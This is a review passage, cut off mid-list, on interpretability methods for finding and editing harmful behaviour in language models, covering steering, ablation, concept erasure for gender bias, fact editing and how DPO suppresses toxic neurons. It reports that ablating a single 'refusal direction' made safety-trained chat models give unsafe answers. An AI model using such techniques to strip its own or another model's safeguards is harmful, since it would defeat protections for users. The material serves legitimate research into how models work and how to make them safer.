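# Harmful circuits and behaviour-related representations in large language models: what has been found and how it is used for editing

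## How behaviour is represented and edited inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The finished model may still produce biased, toxic, deceptive or dangerous text. Developers can address this without examining the model's internals, by adding training examples or filtering inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers instead look for the internal numbers and components that accompany an unwanted behaviour, test whether they cause it, and try to change them.

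Anyone with a model's weights (the fixed numbers learned in training) can run the model on a text, record its activations (the numbers it computes for that input), alter some of them and observe how the output changes. Interpreting the activations is harder, because a single layer produces thousands of unlabelled numbers. Another question throughout the field is whether an edit that stops a behaviour removes the underlying capability or only the model's means of expressing it.

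### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to thousands of entries, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector, one per token, is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (many papers call it a feed-forward layer), and each of the two reads the stream and adds its output back in:

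stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This additive structure makes editing practical because researchers can attribute part of the final output to one component, and a vector they add by hand reaches later layers just as a component's output would.

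An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between tokens and adds its result to the residual stream. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of actionable interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each head into two parts, one that sets how much weight each earlier token receives and one that sets which vector the head moves.

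The MLP works on one token at a time. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the reading of it on which much later work relies. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which it compares with the stream x, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the stream in proportion to the match (f is a simple function that, in their model, turns negative matches into zero):

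MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 65,536 such neurons. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Passages for lower-layer neurons often shared only their last word, while those for upper-layer neurons shared a subject, such as television shows. The value vectors were also partly interpretable. The researchers converted each one into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest passage. In the upper layers, this was true for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

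A neuron can act as a rule of the form "after text like this, make these words more likely". But one neuron rarely determines the output by itself. A typical passage activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single neuron in it. For this reason alone, a search for the one neuron behind a behaviour will often fail.

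### Directions, probes, features and circuits

Most work on harmful behaviour therefore looks at combinations of numbers. A direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept or behaviour varies. The further an activation lies along it, the more of the concept is present. The idea that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it has held up well enough in practice to support most of the methods described here.

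A researcher can find a direction by running the model on two sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and subtracting the average activation for one set from the average for the other. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the activations. Both methods need labelled examples.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions for concepts without using labels. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction, which researchers call superposition. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Each direction in the dictionary is called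 a feature. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) quotes detection scores for 500 concepts from the benchmark AxBench, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Difference of means and probes both reached 0.946, while the SAE feature already paired with each concept reached 0.755. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims in its title that SAEs add little interpretability over ordinary MLP neurons.

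A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the behaviour persists when an experimenter disables every connection outside it.

### Telling a cause from a correlate

A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations with high accuracy shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. An earlier layer might compute something else, such as the topic of the request, that affects both the activations and the refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into three levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and takes refusal as its worked example. At the first level, observing activations can show that refusal is decodable from a layer. At the second, intervening on those activations can show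 that changing them changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will behave the same way on a new jailbreak (an input or change that gets a safety-trained model to answer what it would normally refuse). The third level covers claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt had the activation been different, which require assumptions about what else stays fixed.

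*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured, for 50 behaviours, how far apart the activations of positive and negative examples lay and how well the resulting vector changed the model's output. It found no meaningful relationship between the two. Wide separation makes a concept easy to detect, but it hardly helps predict how well the vector will change the output.

Researchers have three main ways to intervene in a model. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation deletes a component or a direction. Activation patching, the most precise of the three, replaces an activation with one from a different run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then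 runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one activation with the saved one from the same place in the model. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. The comparison isolates the landmark because everything else is the same in both prompts, including the language and the fact that the answer is a place. For the same reason, the method finds only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the prompts.

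The direction in which an activation is copied between runs determines what the experiment tests. Denoising copies the activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not, to test whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction, to test whether the activation is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. Suppose that two heads can each trigger refusal by themselves. Disabling either one changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only the necessity test would dismiss both, while a sufficiency test would find each of them. If refusal instead needs both heads at once, restoring one alone does nothing, but disabling either one stops refusal, so the necessity test finds them.

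Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that are inactive until an experimenter disables the main heads, then replace part of their effect. They cite a measurement by McGrath and colleagues in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. Ablation can therefore make a component look much less important than it is. Joshi and colleagues use "necessary" even more strictly, to mean a claim about what would have happened on a specific input, which an average over prompts can't establish. They still recommend running both tests in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, requires four results as evidence for a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

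Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, typically because they used verbs such as "encodes". This was a pilot study, and its results depend on the team's own mapping of ordinary verbs onto the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. The team attributes the problem to an immature vocabulary and does not conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

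Interventions need controls because any large enough push disturbs a model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo along a direction taken from a probe and along a random one. The random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at double that strength. The probe's direction had a much larger effect. At the lower strength, it moved the outcome 23.70 points up or 17.78 down relative to the random direction. The finding therefore held, but comparing the probe's direction only with an unsteered model would have misjudged the size of its effect. One random vector is a weak control, as the paper acknowledges. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five, each matched in length to the vector under test. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) built its steering vector from half of its 100 items and tested it on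 the other half. It also included a run at zero strength to catch differences that had nothing to do with steering.

Studies that read activations without editing them also need a control. Rumbelow clustered activations from harmful and harmless prompts. In some middle layers of a Llama model without instruction training, she found that 23% to 53% of harmful prompts fell into clusters containing only harmful prompts. The share dropped to almost zero when she shuffled the labels, which rules out the possibility that the clusters were just small enough to contain only harmful prompts by chance.

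Tests of general ability guard against mistaking a broken model for a successfully edited one. A model that an edit has broken will no longer insult anyone or explain how to make a weapon, so it will pass a narrow test for those behaviours. Patching experiments can have the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. They warn that damage that merely flattens all the scores also lowers the wrong answer's score, and so can be mistaken for a restored behaviour.

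### Four formulas and a worked example

The basic edits come down to a few lines of vector arithmetic. Let μ₁ be the average activation on harmful requests and μ₀ the average on harmless ones, both at the same layer and token position. The difference-of-means direction is

r = μ₁ − μ₀, with the unit direction r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives r̂, which keeps the direction but discards the distance between the two averages. Some papers steer with r and others with r̂, so their steering strengths are not directly comparable.

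In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1). They differ only in the first number, so r = (2, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). The table shows three edits applied to two new activations, (2.5, 4) and (1.2, 4), the second of which starts closer to the harmless average. The product r̂ · x measures how far an activation x extends along r̂, which here is its first number.

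| Edit | Formula | (2.5, 4) becomes | (1.2, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by −1 | x′ = x + αr̂, with α = −1 | (1.5, 4) | (0.2, 4) |
| Directional ablation | x′ = x − (r̂ · x)r̂ | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Affine concept editing | x′ = x − (r̂ · x)r̂ + (r̂ · μ₀)r̂ | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so the two activations stay 1.3 apart along the direction and the outcome still depends on where each began. Ablation sets both to 0 along the direction, which is an unusual value because the harmless average is 1 and no ordinary request in this example produces anything near 0.

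Ablation treats the zero vector as the state in which a concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) saw no justification for this, because typical activations lie far from zero and most behaviours are usually present to some degree. They built the method in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* on this observation. Rumbelow likewise notes that residual-stream activations share a large common offset from the origin. The same concern applies to ablating whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing activations with their average slightly more principled than replacing them with zeros. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, zeroing takes a network outside its normal range by construction.

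Affine concept editing replaces the component along r with the harmless average. The full version adds a term, βr, which moves the component from the harmless average at β = 0 to the harmful average at β = 1. With β = 1, both activations in the table would become (3, 4).

Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten models. In Llama 3 8B, contrastive activation addition (steering with a difference-of-means vector) had different effects on harmful and harmless prompts. At strengths too weak to make the model refuse harmless prompts, it still refused harmful ones. The affine edit made its responses to the two kinds of prompt much more similar at the same setting. The two edits differed most in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, which produced nonsense under directional ablation and coherent text under the affine edit. Control was still imperfect, as the best settings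 lay slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that either their directions were flawed or projection had not erased all the information. A more elaborate erasure method, designed to change activations as little as possible, did not help in their preliminary trials.

### Where an edit acts and what it leaves behind

Edits can change a model's activations, its weights or its training. An activation edit is applied while the model runs. It needs no training and its strength is easy to adjust, but it lasts only while it is being applied. A weight edit changes the stored numbers after training, so every copy of the edited model includes it. Zhang and colleagues describe a common form in which researchers retrain a small chosen set of weights and freeze the rest. However, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) proved in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single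 Direction* that a permanent weight change can have exactly the same effect as directional ablation at run time. Training interventions differ more because they act while the behaviour is still forming, for instance by penalising an internal feature that accompanies it.

An edit can *suppress* a capability, which blocks its expression, or *remove* it, which leaves nothing that modest retraining can restore. Arditi and colleagues ablated a single direction in chat models that had declined nearly all harmful requests, and the models then gave unsafe answers. Ordinary safety training had suppressed the ability to give those answers without removing it. An edit intended to make a model safer may also only suppress a capability, and the usual evidence cannot rule this out. A probe may no longer find a concept because the information is stored in a form the probe cannot detect, and Marshall and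 colleagues leave open whether any linear method can completely erase a concept like refusal. An edit may also work only for some phrasings of a question. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which edited facts reverted when the question was reworded.

A single score cannot capture all this, so studies use several. The most obvious score measures the target behaviour, which is harder to measure than it seems. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This rule counts gibberish as compliance, so they added a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether the response was harmful. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) chose its refusal vectors using only the first token of the response, which it lists as a limitation.

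General ability has to be measured separately, usually with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning or a check that the text stays coherent. Over-refusal is another problem, since a model may start to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a running computer program. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* treats false and justified refusals as partly separable. It extracts a vector for false refusals, removes the part that overlaps with the vector for justified ones, and ablates only the remainder, so that the model still declines harmful requests.

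Recovery after retraining is the most direct measure of whether an edit removed a capability. Researchers train the edited model briefly on related material and measure how fast the lost capability returns. A quick return suggests that the capability was still in the weights. But any competent model can learn new things, so the fair comparison is with how fast a similar model that never had the capability learns it.

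## 2016–2023: gender bias and the first methods for erasing a concept

The difference between hiding a concept and removing it first became clear in work on word embeddings, which predate large language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large amount of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and differences between vectors can capture relations between words. For example, man − woman is close to king − queen.

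Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes. They used a public embedding of Google News text with 300 numbers per word. To find a gender direction, they took the differences between ten word pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son, and computed the direction g, of length one, that accounted for most of the variation among them. Their main edit, hard debiasing, applies directional ablation along g to every word that is not gendered by definition, then rescales the word's vector to length one. A second step adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather to differ only along g, which leaves "babysit" equally close to both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. Scores on three standard tests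 of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an indirect bias, in which "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football" although none of the three words is gendered. They reported promising examples after the edit but had no ground truth for measuring its effect on this bias.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of this indirect bias had survived. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words recovered the original gender association for 88.88% of 4,000 others, down from 98.25%. The edit had changed each word's distance to "he" and "she" but barely changed the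 distances among the other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier that sorts résumés could learn the same pattern.

### Erasing a concept by repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, argued that gender occupies many directions, most of which nobody would think to choose by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from labelled examples:

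1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the component that the classifier uses. What remains lies in the classifier's nullspace, where its weights contribute nothing to the score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors. It has to use a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones.
4. Repeat until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class, then combine all the projections into one matrix.

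After 35 rounds of learning and deleting a direction in word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. Deleting ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%.

A small neural network, however, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP is designed only for *linear guarding*, meaning that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than chance. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used, by contrast, now performed at chance. The bias among a word's neighbours also persisted. For profession words, its correlation with the original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

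Each round of INLP also deletes a dimension that may carry other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection that removes the direction between the two groups' averages. The single projection hid gender about as well and changed the vectors less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

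### LEACE: the smallest edit that defeats linear classifiers

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repeated search with a formula. The formula rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average vector, so classes with the same average vector have the same average score. Under any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers, spreading scores around their average never lowers the expected loss, so the classifier gains nothing by giving different vectors different scores.

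For a concept with two classes, equalising the averages means removing the difference-of-means direction r. Directional ablation along r already achieves this. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) adds a way to do it with the least disturbance:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the whitened directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula isolates the part of x that linearly predicts the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it. Among all edits that consist of a linear map and a constant shift and that equalise the averages, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change. This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, including ordinary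 distance.

A small example shows how LEACE changes the vectors less. Suppose two equally large classes have averages (3, 1) and (1, 1), so only the average of the first number depends on the concept. Across both classes, the first number has variance 3, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Replacing the first number with its overall average of 2 makes the class averages equal, with a mean squared change of 3. LEACE instead replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number, x₂ + 1, so the vector (4, 2) becomes (3, 2) rather than (2, 2). The class averages are still equal, because the second number has the same average in both classes, but the mean squared change is only 2.

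Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an early transformer, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Its gender gap, a measure of the difference in how often it correctly identified women's and men's professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

Smaller edits also give better evidence of where a model uses a concept. When the team erased part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information behind, while LEACE removed only 17. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method changed which layer BERT seemed to rely on most for parts of speech.

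The team then applied LEACE to each layer of larger models in turn, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had already changed. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older method without the whitening step raised it to 3.24, so using that method alone would have overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

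### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose half the examples in one class have the value −1 and half have +1, while every example in the other class has the value 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a classifier that squares the value separates them perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle do the same.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They noted that earlier erasure methods designed to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers had generalised poorly to others. They left open whether a model trained under a linear erasure constraint would learn to store the concept nonlinearly. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extended INLP by following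 the gradients of neural-network classifiers to target nonlinear information directly.

Even the linear guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when both groups have the same average. If nine in ten members of one group score +1, the tenth scores −9, and everyone in the other group scores 0, both groups average 0, but a random member of the first group outranks a random member of the second 90% of the time. If the groups were equally large, a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 95% of people correctly, although training with a convex loss would not find it.

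The guarantee also applies to the data as a whole, not to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a classifier could fail to detect gender across all biographies but still detect it among nurses, so they trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. This limitation may explain a less noticed result for LEACE. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier, a single linear layer, to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gender gap rose back to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

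Work from 2026 still builds on LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses it as the main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset, and contrasts this with guarding the concept within each class of the task. Both that paper and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) discuss a successor, SPLINCE, which keeps LEACE's condition and protects useful information better by also preserving the correlation between the vectors and the task label. Its guarantee is still linear. Other researchers have tried to remove gender by switching off features in sparse autoencoders.

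### Tracing gender bias through GPT-2

Erasing a concept from a whole layer does not identify the components that use it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, looked for those components in GPT-2, a family of language models that are small by current standards. They adapted a method from medical statistics that separates a drug's direct effect on a patient from its indirect effects, such as the effect of aspirin the patient takes for a headache the drug caused.

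They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The *total effect* of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

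The team then split this effect for a chosen neuron or attention head:

- The *direct effect* is the change in the ratio when the prompt says "man" but the component keeps its value from the "nurse" prompt.
- The *indirect effect* is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component takes its value from the "man" prompt. This is what researchers now call activation patching.

The test of attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", whose most likely ending depends on which person the model takes "she" to mean. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the remaining heads reduced the effect. The test of neurons used 2,873 prompts about professions. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched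 the full effect, and more than half of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The total effect on these prompts was 112.28 in the trained model and 0.12 in an untrained copy, so the bias came from training.

The effects of individual heads roughly added up to their joint effect, but the effects of individual neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when the team patched all of them together. Testing neurons one at a time therefore greatly understates their combined effect, though it can still find the important ones, since the team picked out the 4% by ranking individual effects.

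The total effect also measures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1 on the first prompt and should still favour "he" after "the man". If that second ratio were 13.1, as in the example, the total effect would be 12.1. Some of the neurons the method finds may therefore carry ordinary information about gender, which an edit would damage along with the stereotype. Vig and colleagues suggested using their method to guide debiasing but did not test such an edit. Their results for BERT and similar models were mixed, and the concentration in a few heads appeared only with some ways of scoring the answers.

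### Editing a fact, and choosing where to edit it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) used this kind of localisation to edit a model's weights. Its search method, causal tracing, adds noise to the vectors of a fact's subject until the model no longer gives the answer. It then restores the original activations at selected layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. On average, the largest effects were in early MLP layers, and the team used this result to choose where to edit.

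The edit itself, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, M, as a memory that maps keys to values. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the aim is to make a model name England as the country whose president is Emmanuel Macron. The key k\* is the input that reaches M for this subject, and the value v\* is an output that leads to the new answer. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change, is enough to connect them:

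M′ = M + (v\* − Mk\*)qᵀ / (q · k\*)

Multiplying M′ by k\* gives v\*. The output for any other key k changes in proportion to q · k, so a good choice of q leaves the outputs for most other subjects almost unchanged. ROME chooses q using statistics from a larger body of text.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool that changes one fact at a time. Its edits work in only one direction. Changing a model's answer to where the Space Needle is does not change its answer to which landmark Seattle is known for, so an edit can overwrite one route to a fact and leave another in place. Researchers later used the same view of MLPs as memories to find value vectors that promote toxic words.

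ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME separately at nine layers, from the first to the last. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

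Tracing results were a poor guide to where edits would work. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits, yet edits to those facts still worked.

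ROME averaged above 96% success at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But success at almost every layer also counts against the idea that an edit must target the place where a fact is stored.

One objection is that tracing and editing are different tasks, since tracing restores a true answer from a noisy prompt while ROME inserts a false answer into a clean one. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four variants of the editing task, including one that, like tracing, used noisy prompts and aimed for the true answer. In that variant, tracing predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor. They reported that the main result also held for other models, datasets, editing methods and ways of localising facts.

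They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how information moves through a model. The two findings are compatible because the residual stream carries forward what each layer adds, so an edit at one layer can override information that the model retrieves at another.

Despite this result, researchers still locate a component before editing it. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which covers more than 200 papers, is organised around this practice. But in many of the studies that Hase and colleagues reviewed, researchers had treated a successful edit as proof that they had found the right component. That conclusion also requires testing whether the same edit fails when applied elsewhere.

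## 2022–2024: where toxic language comes from and what training does to it

Models trained on text from the web learn to produce insults, slurs and obscenities. Researchers measure this toxicity with automatic classifiers such as Google's Perspective API. The usual test is the hardest part of the RealToxicityPrompts collection, about 1,200 sentence openings that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. Toxicity was a convenient early target for interpretability research because much of it depends on particular words, and researchers had found a way to read individual neurons as lists of words.

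### Reading a neuron as a list of words

A language model scores each word w in its vocabulary by multiplying the final residual stream with a vector for that word, e_w. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the same multiplication to the value vectors of single MLP neurons. If a neuron with value vector v and activation m adds mv to the stream x, then

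p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

The product e_w · v depends only on the weights, so sorting the vocabulary by it gives a fixed list of the words that the neuron promotes when its activation m is positive. The size of m sets how strongly the neuron promotes them on a given input. If the product is 2 for one word and 0 for another, an activation of 1.5 multiplies the odds of the first word against the second by e³, or about 20. The formula ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output.

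Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 words of randomly chosen value vectors. In GPT-2, 37% of the words belonged to a concept the students could name, such as drinks, compared with 16% for random vectors. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the shares were 55.1% and 22.7%. The summed output of a whole MLP layer was harder to interpret. Only 11.8% of its top words in GPT-2 fitted a concept, leaving aside common function words and punctuation.

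The study also found that MLP layers work mainly by promoting words. A word reaches the top of the ranking because a few neurons strongly raise its score, and it usually loses that place because another word's score rises above it. Geva and colleagues therefore reduced toxicity by strengthening harmless words. In less than five minutes, they picked ten value vectors in GPT-2 with top words such as "safe" and "thank", then fixed the corresponding neurons' activations at a high value. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Geva and colleagues pointed out that the method leaves the information in the model unchanged and affects only how strongly the model expresses it.

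### What preference training did to GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the neurons that promote toxic words in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 4,096 MLP neurons each. They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then searched the model for value vectors that point in nearly the same direction as the probe.

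The word lists showed that these vectors covered different kinds of toxicity. Several promoted swear words, one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The team also condensed 128 of the vectors into a few main directions.

To test whether these vectors affect the output, Lee and colleagues subtracted them one at a time from the last layer's residual stream while GPT-2 continued 1,199 of the test prompts.

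| Change to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.56 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 |
| Subtract the main direction of the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.208 | 23.34 |

They set the strength of each subtraction so that perplexity was close to that of the preference-trained model in the last row, which makes the toxicity scores comparable. The comparison lacks a random direction as a control. Subtraction removes the same amount at every token, whether or not the neuron was active there. The results therefore show that the direction affects toxicity, but are weaker evidence that the neuron normally causes it.

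Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log [p(good) / p₀(good)] − β log [p(bad) / p₀(bad)])

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the good continuation gains probability relative to the bad one, with both measured against the original model. The training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2's ordinary continuations were the good examples, and the bad ones came from steering GPT-2 towards the probe's direction. After training, the model continued the prompt "Holy" with "cow" instead of a swear word.

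Lee and colleagues then compared the weights before and after training. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version (1 would mean an identical direction), including the toxic value vectors and the keys that activate them. The neurons that promote toxic words were still there, but they were less active. Each neuron is active in a region of activation space defined by its key. On the same prompts, the trained model's residual stream had shifted by a consistent offset, out of many of the toxic neurons' regions.

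The offset came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative value instead of zero. In the layers just before the toxic neuron that Lee and colleagues examined, most value vectors had shifted slightly in the direction *opposite* to the offset, and the negative activations reversed these shifts. For example, an activation of −0.1 multiplied by a change of −0.02 contributes +0.002. Thousands of these negligible contributions can together move the residual stream. They suspect that the changes were so small because DPO discourages departures from the original model.

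They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them, and confirmed this by restoring the toxic behaviour to its original level.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three newer models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of preference data. Then, in each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO works mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this patch should reproduce most of its effect. The scores below come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so the GPT-2 figures differ from Lee's.

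| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons thus explain less than a quarter of the reduction in every model, and very little of it in Llama and Gemma. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron's output extends along the probe's toxic direction t, which is m(v · t). DPO barely changes v, so the difference must come from m. They sorted the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell into four groups:

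- Neurons with vectors that point towards toxicity and with positive activations, which DPO lowered. Lee's toxic neurons belong here.
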